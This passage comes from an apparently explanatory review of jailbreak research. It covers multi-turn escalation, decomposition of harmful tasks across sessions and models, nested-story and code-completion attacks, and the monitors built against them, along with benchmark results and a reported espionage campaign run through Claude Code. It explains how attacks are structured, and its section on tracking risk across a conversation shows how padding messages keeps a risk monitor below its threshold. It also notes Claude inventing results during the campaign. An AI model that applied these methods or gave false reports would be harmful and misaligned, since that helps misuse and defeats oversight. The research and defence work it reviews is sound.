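### More attempts

The number of attempts allowed can change the apparent ranking of attacks. *MT-JailBench* compares five attacks on 159 harmful requests, first with their original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the model. A second test limited them to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no fresh starts. Against GPT-4o, the success rate of ActorAttack, which can switch between several lines of questioning, fell from 64.8% to 30.8%. Crescendo's rose slightly, from 74.2% to 79.3%, so it seems to need few attempts.

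The method of judging made an even larger difference to the measured success of some attacks. Foot-in-the-Door succeeded in 86.8% of attempts against GPT-4o when scored by its own judge, but in only 17.6% when three judges had to agree. The table compares the original results with those under the smaller budget and with all three judges in agreement.

| Attack | GPT-4o, original conditions | GPT-4o, controlled conditions | GPT-5, original conditions | GPT-5, controlled conditions |
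|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| ActorAttack | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |

Crescendo goes from fourth place to first against GPT-4o, although it is the oldest and one of the simplest of the five. Much of the apparent progress since 2024 therefore came from larger budgets and more lenient judges. Some of the progress was real, since X-Teaming still did better than Crescendo against GPT-5. An attack that combined Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's methods for rewriting and retrying beat both on 19 of 21 models.

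Repeated attempts and feedback can help an attacker even when the target doesn't remember earlier messages. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, tested this with 21 scenarios in which one model attacks another. The attacking model receives all the earlier replies, but the defending model treats each message as a new conversation. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first message and 8.3–19.0% of the time within 15 rounds.

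Repetition, rather than the attacker's ability to adapt, could explain much of this increase. If each message had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker sending 15 messages would succeed at least once 14% of the time. A 1.4% chance per message would be enough to reach 19%. To measure the value of feedback, researchers would need to compare these results with those of an attacker that also sends 15 messages but receives none of the replies.

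Jain and colleagues also found that using three attacking models instead of only the best one uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall failure rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. A developer who tests a model with one attacker, or looks only at the average, could easily miss such a weakness.

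### What happens inside the model

A defence that works well against single messages can fail against a conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied circuit breakers, additional training that disrupts a model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful text. The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks not used in training. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated Crescendo attacks on a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, an automated scorer judged 54.2% successful.

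The two figures come from different requests and different judges, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The same model without circuit breakers is a fairer comparison, and 64.2% of the Crescendo attacks succeeded on it. Circuit breakers therefore reduced the success rate by only ten percentage points.

The sample was also small. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose ten harmful goals and report 20 attacks on each goal for each model, or 200 per model. With 20 attacks per goal, every success rate should be a multiple of 5%, but most of the published rates are not. The rates for the model with circuit breakers are consistent with a total of about 153 attacks, which suggests that some runs were not counted. The rates for individual goals ranged from 7.1% to 94.4%. The researchers also found that the automated scorer did not always agree with their own definition of success, so they carried out five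 attacks by hand to study them more closely.

To find out why these attacks worked, the researchers trained classifiers on the model's activations for single requests and replies, half of them harmful. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on new examples of the same kind. The researchers then applied them to the final, harmful reply in each of the five Crescendo conversations, varying how many earlier turns the model received. Although the reply stayed the same, the classifiers generally labelled fewer of its tokens as harmful when the model received more turns. The largest drop usually came from adding just one earlier turn.

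Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that Crescendo keeps the model's activations in a region associated with harmless text, so neither the model's refusal training nor the circuit breakers take effect. However, they trained the classifiers only on single exchanges, and they acknowledge that the classifiers' scores may have fallen because a long conversation differs from the training examples in other ways.

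Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They ran Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming on three small open-weight models and compared the models' activations at the end of the user's messages in harmful and harmless conversations. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in the space of activations:

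v = mean(h in harmful conversations) − mean(h in harmless conversations)

Here h is the list of activations at a given token. Multiplying each activation by the matching number in v and adding the results gives a score for a new conversation. Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart as they progressed, especially when the model received the full history. This suggests that the activations contain evidence of harm even while an attack is succeeding.

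The studies may be compatible because they measured different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the model's replies with classifiers trained on single exchanges, while Husieva and Alvarez examined the user's messages and calculated their most successful direction from whole conversations. A detector trained on single requests could fail on a conversation even though the activations contain enough information for one trained on conversations to work.

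Husieva and Alvarez also calculated a direction in the activations that separates successful attacks from failed ones. They used it as a stand-in for the refusal direction, whose strength correlates with refusal. This stand-in was only weakly aligned with the direction for harm, so a model's activations may represent harm without making a refusal much more likely. The stand-in is imperfect because an attack can fail without a refusal. Later messages in an attack are often more explicit, which could explain why they are easier to classify. Neither study changed the activations to test whether these differences cause the attacks to succeed.

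The direction for harm also varied between attacks. Directions from Crescendo and ActorAttack were fairly similar, but those from X-Teaming had little in common with either. Detectors generally worked best on the attack they were trained on, so one trained only on Crescendo might miss other kinds of escalation.

### Reminders and training

One simple defence is to add a reminder to every user message telling the model to behave responsibly. Russinovich and colleagues tested two versions of this on GPT-4 in 2024. Both reduced Crescendo's success on the more difficult requests but made little difference on requests for political misinformation. Crescendo regained some of its lost success when the attacker had more turns and could backtrack more.

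Training on multi-turn attacks has produced larger improvements. He and colleagues identified the turns that contributed most to successful attacks and trained Qwen2.5-7B to prefer safer replies at those turns and at the end of the conversation. They compared their method with two earlier ones, SafeMT and MUSE-D. The table gives success rates for three multi-turn attacks, including the researchers' own trained attacker, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

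| Training | ActorAttack | MUSE-A | He and colleagues' attacker | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 47.2% | 51.6% | 87.8% | 86.5% |
| SafeMT | 3.1% | 9.4% | 28.3% | 81.0% |
| MUSE-D | 30.8% | 6.3% | 50.9% | 82.5% |
| He and colleagues' method | 15.7% | 1.9% | 9.4% | 84.5% |

The team that developed ActorAttack also developed SafeMT, and the team that developed MUSE-A also developed MUSE-D. Each defence worked best against its own team's attack, so robustness to one attack is a poor guide to robustness against others. The method from He and colleagues protected more consistently, but they too had trained the model on conversations from one of the attacks in the test.

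Their method had little effect on test scores. Accuracy fell by two percentage points in mathematics, rose from 34.2% to 35.6% on difficult science questions, and hardly changed on a broad test of knowledge. These tests don't show how the training affects ordinary conversations. A model that had learned to treat any gradual approach to a sensitive subject as an attack might still answer exam questions well while refusing a history student's follow-up question.

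### Tracking risk across a conversation

A developer can add a monitor that follows the conversation instead of retraining the model. In the bookshop example, a classifier could score each message from 0 to 1 for how close it comes to asking for the detective novel's ending. One system blocks any message that scores above 0.5. Another adds up the scores and blocks the conversation when the total passes 1. The scores below are invented.

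| Conversation | Invented scores | Highest score | Total | Check on each message | Check on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer works towards the ending in five messages | 0.05, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.30 | Allowed | Blocked at message 5 |
| A reading group plans its year in 20 messages | 0.06 each | 0.06 | 1.20 | Allowed | Blocked at message 17 |

Checking each message separately misses the escalation because no score exceeds 0.5. Adding up the scores catches it, but also blocks the reading group, which has only talked about detective novels for a long time. Any system that only adds up scores will block a long enough conversation unless nearly all the messages score zero.

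A developer could reduce this problem by giving older messages less weight. If sₜ is the score of message t, the running risk Rₜ could be

Rₜ = 0.7Rₜ₋₁ + sₜ

With this rule, the customer's risk reaches 0.87 at the fifth message, while the reading group's never exceeds 0.2, so a threshold of 0.8 would separate them. But an attacker who knew the rule could put two irrelevant messages, each scoring 0, between steps, which would keep the risk from exceeding 0.56. An innocent reviewer who asked four questions in a row about the plot, each scoring 0.35, would reach 0.89 and be blocked. A longer memory would make this padding less effective, but would also bring back more of the false alarms in long conversations.

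Length can mislead researchers as well. In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) represented each message and reply as a point in space and tried to predict from the path between the points whether a Crescendo attack would succeed. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful attack scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their system scored 0.991 on 7,525 attacks.

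Almost all of this came from the number of turns. Successful attacks stopped after an average of 3.3 turns, while failed ones continued to the limit of eight. When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations that had lasted at least that long, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Only about 30% of the attacks that the system predicted would succeed did so, compared with 21.9% of all attacks in the sample. The shape of a conversation therefore seems to help predict whether an attack will succeed, but not well enough to justify blocking anyone on that basis alone. The experiment included only attacks, so it didn't measure how often the system would flag innocent conversations.

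TurnGate is a trained monitor that decides after each turn whether to let a conversation continue. In its original training, rewards from all later turns influence each decision. Wei, Lee and Erichson tested whether this was necessary by training versions that took fewer later turns into account. With the original blocking threshold, counting more later turns generally helped. When they chose a suitable threshold for each version, the differences almost disappeared, and a version trained only on the current turn's reward did nearly as well as the original. All the versions could still read the earlier conversation, so the result does not show that a monitor can ignore it.

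Wei, Lee and Erichson compared the versions mainly by F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number. It does not measure how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary users. A developer could measure this by testing a monitor on real traffic, as Anthropic did with its classifiers, and reporting the false-alarm rate separately for long conversations.

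## Harmful tasks divided into harmless requests

In a decomposition attack, someone divides a harmful task into requests that are each harmless, usually sends them in separate conversations, and combines the answers outside the model. A monitor that follows only one conversation can't catch an attack that is spread across several.

Suppose the child in the marzipan example stops asking the family's baking assistant for a recipe. Instead, the child asks how to grind almonds finely and, in a new conversation, how to bind a dry mixture with icing sugar and egg white. Neither reply mentions marzipan, and people making biscuits ask the same questions. The child then combines the two answers in the kitchen to make marzipan.

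A decomposition attack needs no forbidden request or forbidden reply, so even a classifier that judged every exchange perfectly would allow each one. By contrast, payload splitting gives the model a forbidden request in pieces, and multi-turn escalation ends in a forbidden reply.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, set three conditions for a decomposition attack. The service must refuse the whole task, the attacker's own model must be unable to complete it without the service, and the task must divide into requests that a classifier should allow when it checks each one alone. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses similar conditions. Both exclude tasks that a weak model could do by itself, since an attacker would have no reason to divide them.

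### Whether this is a jailbreak

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, say that dividing a harmful task into harmless requests is not jailbreaking, because the attacker uses each model as its developer intended. The risk would remain even if nobody could jailbreak the model. Hong and colleagues do include the technique, which they call session-splitting, in their survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, because recombining the replies produces prohibited content.

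Whether a true decomposition attack counts as a jailbreak depends on what the defence is supposed to prevent. If the aim is to stop the model from producing certain text, none of the requests is a jailbreak, but together they amount to one if the aim is to stop people from getting harmful results out of the service. The choice of term makes little difference to defence, since Hong and colleagues also conclude that detection requires linking the sessions. It matters more for testing, because a company could measure its model's resistance to jailbreaks thoroughly and learn nothing about this attack.

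### Safe models in combination

Jones and colleagues argue that models which are safe individually can be dangerous together. Their argument has three premises:

1. The most capable models refuse malicious requests. Weaker models that anyone can download will often comply, but lack the ability to do the task well.
2. Many malicious tasks combine a hard part that is harmless with an easy part that is malicious.
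3. An attacker can use both kinds of model and give each part to the one that suits it.

An attacker who divides a harmful task between a weaker and a stronger model may be able to complete it even though neither model would do so alone, and without the stronger model producing anything malicious. Testing each model separately would miss this danger.

The researchers tested this on 300 tasks, each calling for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. A strong model wrote a secure program without being told about the flaw, and a weaker model then edited the program to add it. GPT-4 judged whether the result worked and contained the flaw. The table gives success rates when the strong model was Claude 3 Opus.

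| Weak model | Alone, in one step | Alone, in two steps | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Opus alone never succeeded because it almost always refused. Splitting the task into two steps for the same weak model barely helped or made things worse, so the gain came from combining models. Jones and colleagues emphasise the largest gain of the five, in which two models that each succeeded less than 3% of the time alone reached 43% together. The weak model had to be able to edit the program but unable to write it, and only Llama 2 70B fitted that description well.

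One objection is that the attacker must already know how to divide a dangerous task into harmless parts and combine the answers. In the coding test, the researchers supplied the plan. A person who can do that and also notice a wrong answer may already know most of what they need.

Jones and colleagues accept part of this. They limit their claim to attackers who want to automate the work or who need something beyond human ability, because an attacker who could produce the result unaided gains nothing from the models. They also had the weak model do the planning. It wrote three harmless tasks related to the malicious one, Opus solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. On 130 hacking-script tasks, Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% to 21.5%, and Mistral 7B's from 2.3% to 5.4%. An attacker can therefore do without a human planner, but these gains were modest. GPT-4 judged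 which scripts worked, which a real attacker would have to find out independently.

### Measuring covert misuse

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) point out that newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not refuse the example tasks from the 2024 paper. If a model will answer a question directly, a test cannot show what an attacker gains by dividing the question. They therefore built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a procedure for generating questions that strong models refuse and weak models cannot answer.

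GPT-4.1 rewrote multiple-choice questions from an existing set on hazardous knowledge to make them harder and more harmful. The researchers kept a question only if three strong models that did not refuse it gave the same answer, which they used in place of an expert's, if Claude Sonnet refused it, and if weak models answered it incorrectly in at least four of five runs. About 1% of the candidates passed, which left 50 biology questions. The researchers also produced 15 cybersecurity questions.

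They define the uplift from a strong model on a set of tasks T as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_attack is the share of questions that the attacker answers correctly with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model answers correctly alone. The weak model was usually Qwen2.5-7B. It divided each question, sent the parts to the strong model and worked out an answer from the replies. In an improved version, the researchers first trained it on 700 examples of how to divide harmless exam questions.

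The table shows the share of biology questions answered correctly with four of the seven strong models tested. Each attack could query the strong model up to 12 times per question.

| Strong model | Direct question | Best of four jailbreaks | Decomposition | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
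| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |

Decomposition had its largest advantage against GPT-5, which refused nearly every direct question. Jailbreaks worked better against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most questions anyway. But GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the smaller questions, apparently because many still looked harmful, so the test partly measures how well Qwen disguised its requests.

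The scores also overstate how much the strong model contributed. With four options per question, guessing gives 25%, and Qwen scored about 30% when it carried out every step itself. GPT-5's help therefore added about 20 percentage points, bringing the score to about 50%. An attacker with a better open-weight model may gain even less. Qwen3-235B answered 73% of the questions correctly both with and without GPT-5's help, while Qwen2.5-72B improved from 68% to 78%.

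Uplift was smaller on the cybersecurity questions. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to lower refusal rates, since dividing a question gains little if the model would have answered it whole. On the milder questions they started with, which strong models answer freely, dividing reduced accuracy. Refusals can't fully explain the difference, though, because the uplift formula compares the attack with the weak model, not with a direct question to the strong one. There were also only 15 questions, so each answer changes the score by almost seven percentage points.

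### Divided tasks in real campaigns

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented real case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. The company confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

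The attackers built software that divided each operation into technical tasks, such as scanning for vulnerabilities and checking stolen credentials, and assigned them to separate instances of Claude. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate on its own. The software, rather than any one instance, tracked the operation and combined results across sessions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose targets and approved the main steps.

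This attack combined decomposition with role-play, which Anthropic says was the key to getting Claude to take part. The operators posed as employees of security companies who were testing defences. If they needed this cover story, some of the tasks were presumably not harmless enough to succeed without it. The case also supports part of the objection about joining the answers. Claude sometimes invented results or claimed to have credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check what it reported.

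The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them over the next ten days. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), this way of operating has since spread to every class of attacker the company has investigated. That claim is about autonomous attacks in general, not about how often attackers divide tasks to avoid refusals.

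A less dramatic case fits the definition better. Brown and colleagues cite an OpenAI report on people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. The fraudulent applicants asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, which honest applicants also request.

### Monitoring across requests

Brown and colleagues found that a classifier checking one prompt at a time had trouble with divided questions. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, had an AUROC of 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but 0.60, not far above chance, on the parts of divided questions. Training it on examples of each attack raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

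They then built a monitor that keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from each user's history and gives them to a model to judge together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. However, when one prompt in 100 was harmful and the monitor had to catch 90% of harmful cases, only 13% of its alerts were correct, compared with 1.5% when prompts were checked individually.

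Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose recording what each user has obtained instead of how suspicious their requests look. Experts first list the components of a harmful task. If T is that list, sₜ is the set of components the user obtained in session t, and Cₜ is everything obtained so far, then

Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁ ∪ sₜ

and the system flags the user when

|Cₜ ∩ T| ÷ |T| ≥ θ

where θ is a threshold the developer chooses. An irrelevant session adds nothing to the record and cannot remove anything from it. This is an advantage against a patient attacker, but it could be a problem for a keen baker, who might complete the marzipan list after several years of making other things. The method also covers only harmful tasks that experts have already listed.

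Isak and Dressman tested the attack on nine models with two harmful tasks. Average success rose from 18.7% with a single prompt to 37.4% with separate sessions, though they made no meaningful difference with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A monitor also has to raise the alarm at the right time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents at work. These included 582 harmful tasks divided into 3 to 13 requests, and 583 harmless counterparts. For each harmful transcript, the researchers defined a harm window:

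W = [E, O]

E is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful, and O is the message in which it carries out the attacker's goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 (E) and sends the stolen data at message 68 (O). An alarm at message 1 would interrupt work that still looks innocent, and an alarm at message 71 would be too late because the data would already have been sent.

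The better monitors had an AUROC of about 0.95 on divided tasks. When allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts, most caught 78–96% of the harmful ones. But monitors that judged the agent's actions raised their first alarm inside the harm window in only 33–50% of cases. Nearly all the others came too early, often at preparatory steps. On most models, these monitors also flagged 28–48% of transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

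These tasks were probably easier to detect than true decomposition attacks. A monitor that judged only the agent's current message had an AUROC of 0.90, so some steps must have been harmful on their own. The monitors could also read the whole task in one conversation, whereas a real attacker might spread it over many.

### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if attackers are rare. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is malicious, and that a monitor flags 90% of malicious users and 1% of innocent ones. These figures are invented. A service with a million users would have 100 malicious users, of whom the monitor would flag 90. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent users. The chance that a flagged user is malicious is therefore

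90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

or about one in 112. Improving detection would barely help, since catching all 100 malicious users would raise the figure only to 1%. Reducing false alarms matters far more. For half of the flagged users to be malicious, the monitor could flag only about one innocent user in 11,000. At the 10% false-alarm rate that Pramod and colleagues allowed, fewer than one flagged user in 1,000 would be malicious.

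A service that automatically banned everyone it flagged would therefore punish mostly innocent people. It could instead use the first flag to decide whom to examine more closely. A second check with the same accuracy and unrelated mistakes would leave 81 malicious users and about 100 innocent ones flagged. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because a toxicologist with unusual but legitimate questions could look suspicious to both checks. Companies combine automatic and human checks. Anthropic has published an analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it identified through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team.

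Nobody outside the companies knows how common these attacks are. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) notes that estimating this would require private logs, which its researchers did not have.

### Accounts, providers and privacy

All these monitors require information about which requests belong together. Suppose three accounts each send one harmless question. The company receives the same text at the same times whether three strangers sent the questions or one person did and later combined the answers. Sun and colleagues prove that no analysis of the requests can distinguish these cases when the records are identical. A more intelligent monitor would not help, because the records don't show who receives the answers.

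A company can be stricter with new accounts if the innocent people who ask for the same information as attackers mostly have established ones. If innocent people often use new accounts too, the company can block more attackers only by blocking more innocent users. Sun and colleagues also tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks. Each policy was meant to refuse no more than 1% of harmless requests for the same information and 0.5% of unrelated requests. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded a limit.

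The result assumes that the attacker can keep the accounts unconnected, which takes effort. Brown and colleagues note that new accounts may require new payment details, and that switching between accounts can itself look unusual. A well-funded operator can still manage many accounts. According to a report carried by WDEZ, a local station, Anthropic attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, made through more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent. The alleged purpose was to train Alibaba's own models on Claude's replies, not to divide a harmful task, and Anthropic evidently managed to connect the accounts.

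Companies could make accounts easier to link by verifying identities or charging for new accounts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that strong identity checks reduce users' access and privacy. A person without the right documents might lose the service, and someone with an embarrassing medical question might not ask it. Searching old conversations creates further problems, even when the company knows who sent them. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* lists three: consent, how long to keep the histories, and who may read them.

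A company also cannot monitor requests sent to another company or to a model running on the attacker's own computer. In the coding test by Jones and colleagues, the weak model alone carried out the malicious step. The provider of the strong model would have received only a request for a secure program, so even a complete record of that user's requests would contain no attack.

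## Instructions nested inside other instructions

An attacker who nests a request inside other text sends it all at once, so a monitor doesn't have to link separate conversations to find it. Researchers use "nesting" for two attacks. In scenario nesting, the attacker places a request inside a fiction, a coding exercise or another task, sometimes several layers deep, and one model reads all of it. In recursive prompt injection, the attacker gets one model to write an instruction that a second model reads and obeys. Better refusal training can help against scenario nesting. Recursive prompt injection depends more on how the developer connected the models, and it can work even when the instruction itself is harmless.

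### Stories and unfinished tasks

The best-known examples of scenario nesting date from 2023. *DeepInception* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that asks a model to write a story whose characters invent stories of their own. The harmful request becomes something the characters discuss. In the marzipan example, the child might ask for a puppet show about bakers who put on a smaller puppet show, in which smaller bakers explain how to make marzipan. The wording is mostly fixed, and an attacker fills in the setting, the goal, and the number of characters and layers, then sends a single message.

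Li and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each reply and reported the average rating as a percentage, which is different from a success rate. DeepInception scored 41.6% with GPT-4, 42.8% with Llama 2 and 71.2% with Vicuna, an open-weight model with weaker safety training. The lowest possible score in this comparison seems to be 20%, because several attacks that apparently failed completely scored exactly that. If every reply were either completely harmless or as harmful as possible, a score of 41.6% would mean that about 27% of the attacks had succeeded. On the Jailbench set of requests, the same attack scored only 21.6–22.8% with five models, including GPT-4.

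*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) describes ReNeLLM, a tool that disguises a harmful request and then nests it inside another task. A language model first rewrites the request using one to six operations in random order, such as shortening it, misspelling sensitive words or translating part of it. After checking that the new version is still harmful, the tool places it in one of three unfinished tasks: a program to complete, a table to fill in or a story to continue. If the target model does not give a harmful reply, the tool starts again with a different combination.

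The researchers tested ReNeLLM on the 520 requests in AdvBench, with GPT-4 as the judge. They also tested some of its components separately, as the table shows.

| Form of the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.9% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Misspelled | 0.4% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Inside a program to complete | 95.4% | 14.8% | 11.4% | 1.4% |
| Inside a program to complete, with misspelling | 90.2% | 37.5% | 26.9% | 19.6% |
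| Full ReNeLLM | 86.9% | 58.9% | 69.6% | 62.8% |

Misspelling achieved almost nothing by itself, and nesting alone was enough only for GPT-3.5. On the other three models, combining the two worked much better than using either alone. The full tool did best on those models, but it could also keep trying until a prompt worked on Claude 2, an advantage unrelated to nesting. When the researchers made six prompts for each request and counted the request as a success if any of them worked, the success rate rose to 96.0% on GPT-4 and 97.9% on Claude 2.

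### Hypnosis, attention or unfamiliar formats

Li and colleagues took their explanation from Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which 65% of participants were willing to give another person potentially dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. They argue that a nested story "hypnotises" a model, moving it from a serious state into a relaxed one in which it follows instructions without considering the danger. They express part of the idea as a probability, which in simplified notation is

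P(S, H | R) = P(S | R) × P(H | S, R)

Here R is the attacker's prompt, S is the story that the model writes and H is the harmful text inside it. Harmful text may be very unlikely after a direct request but quite likely once the model has written a story around it. In the researchers' test, Llama 2 assigned a higher probability to a set of harmful replies after a DeepInception story than after a direct request.

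But the formula is the ordinary rule for the probability of two things happening together, so it holds for any text. The measurement shows that the story makes a difference, which we would also expect if the model's safety training contained no stories of this kind.

A hypnotised model should stay compliant for a while. Li and colleagues tested this by sending new requests directly, with no story, after a successful attack. With two such requests, the average harmfulness score fell from 41.6% to 27.2% for GPT-4, from 42.8% to 27.6% for Llama 2 and from 71.2% to 50.9% for Vicuna. It held steady only for Falcon, another open-weight model. The scores stayed above 20%, so the earlier conversation still had some effect, possibly through the ordinary influence of accumulated context, which Crescendo exploits without any fiction.

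Ding and colleagues offer a different explanation, that nesting shifts a model's attention. They calculated how strongly each word of a prompt influenced the model, using one request in several forms. In the plain request, the harmful words and the command had the most influence. In the nested versions, influence spread towards words describing the outer task, such as those asking the model to improve a table. The researchers conclude that the model has started to put usefulness ahead of safety.

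A few coloured examples are weak evidence for this. A longer prompt has more words to share the influence, so some spreading would occur even if the spreading had no effect on refusals. However, other results in the same paper suggest that the models could recognise many of the requests as harmful and answered them anyway. When Ding and colleagues asked GPT-4 to classify ReNeLLM's prompts as harmful or not, it caught enough to cut the attack's success by 89.4%. Yet GPT-4 itself had complied with 58.9% of the requests. Adding an instruction to put safety first reduced the success rate to 4.9% on GPT-4 and to zero on Claude 2. GPT-3.5 needed a further reminder to scrutinise the prompt, which brought its rate down from 82.1% to 3.3%.

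The plainer explanation is mismatched generalisation. Developers had trained these models to refuse direct questions but had given them few examples of harmful requests in half-finished programs or stories within stories. Ding and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B extra training that included harmful requests in the form of programs to complete. Afterwards, the success rate of attacks using tables fell from 100% to zero, but the rate for stories to continue was still 88.1%. The researchers attribute the difference to the similarity between completing a program and filling in a table. If the training had taught the model to resist distraction in general, it should have helped with stories too.

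Peng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, looked for a cause inside the model. They compared a model's activations for plain harmful requests with its activations for the same requests inside a scenario, and used the difference to calculate a direction for that scenario. They also trained a probe to score how strongly the activations indicate a refusal. For all twelve scenarios they tried, pushing a plain request's activations along the scenario's direction lowered the refusal score, much as the real scenario did. Because they changed the activations directly, the result is better evidence of cause than a visualisation of attention, although they measured the probe's score and not whether the model complied.

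They then searched for other internal features that lower the refusal score and had a language model turn these into new scenarios. The strongest features differed greatly between models. Of the top 100, 96 in Ministral-3-8B responded most often to text from GitHub, a code-sharing site, while 86 in Qwen3.5-9B responded most often to ordinary web pages. Many of the resulting scenarios had no characters or plot. One presented the request as a software fault, and another as an entry in a configuration list. A theory about hypnotic stories does not easily explain why a list would work. Gaps in training can explain it, but this explanation may be too easy, since anyone can attribute any successful attack to a gap afterwards. Confirming it would require access to the companies' training data, or more experiments like the one on Llama 2 13B, in which researchers add one format and test others.

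### Whether extra layers help

Li and colleagues report that replies became more harmful as the number of layers rose from one to five. On Llama 2, a fictional setting with several layers worked better than either a setting without extra layers or layers without a varied setting. With too many layers, a model's replies sometimes strayed from the attacker's goal.

These results may reflect the length of the stories rather than any weakening of refusals by depth. A five-layer story is usually longer than a one-layer story and discusses the request more, so the judge has more text in which to find something harmful. Comparing five-layer and one-layer stories of the same length would separate the two effects.

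The choice of setting may matter more than the number of layers. Peng and colleagues kept DeepInception's structure but rewrote the outer setting to suit each request, using scenarios they had discovered. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate rose from 33.3% to 84.5% on one set of requests and from 50.0% to 88.5% on another. Scenarios that a language model invented without analysis of the target did almost as well, at 81.2% and 86.7%, so much of the improvement seems to come from fitting the setting to the request.

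Peng and colleagues also tested whether two different scenarios together do more than either alone. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the average changes in the refusal score when the researchers activate the feature behind each scenario, and Δ₁₂ the change when they activate both. The interaction is

Γ = Δ₁₂ − (Δ₁ + Δ₂)

As an invented example, suppose one feature lowers the score by 2 points, the other by 3, and both together by 8. Then Γ is −8 − (−5) = −3, so the pair lowers the score by 3 points more than the sum of the separate effects.

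For three models and two attacks, the researchers used this measure to choose ten pairs per model and merged each pair into one scenario. They compared these with single scenarios, random pairs and pairs chosen only for the sum of their separate effects. On the first attempt, the pairs with a strong interaction did best in all six combinations of model and attack, by 2.5 to 5.6 percentage points over the nearest alternative. But against Qwen3.5-9B, one of the two attacks soon did better with single scenarios.

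In one case on Llama-3.1-8B, merging two technical formats raised first-turn success by 28 points over the better of the two alone. By the end of the attack the difference was only 2 points, because nearly everything had succeeded by then. A second layer can therefore save an attacker some attempts if it differs in kind from the first. There is little reason to think that a fourth or fifth nested story adds much.

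### Newer models

*Jailbreaking LLMs via Semantically Relevant Nested Scenarios with Targeted Toxic Knowledge* (Xu, Gao and Dou, 2025) describes DeepInception and ReNeLLM as still functional but easily detectable because safety training has improved. Its evidence is citations of earlier work and one ReNeLLM prompt that a model refuses. It also reproduces results in which DeepInception got the most harmful possible rating on 14% to 70% of requests, depending on which of six models from 2024 was the target. "Easily detectable" was therefore an exaggeration for some of those models.

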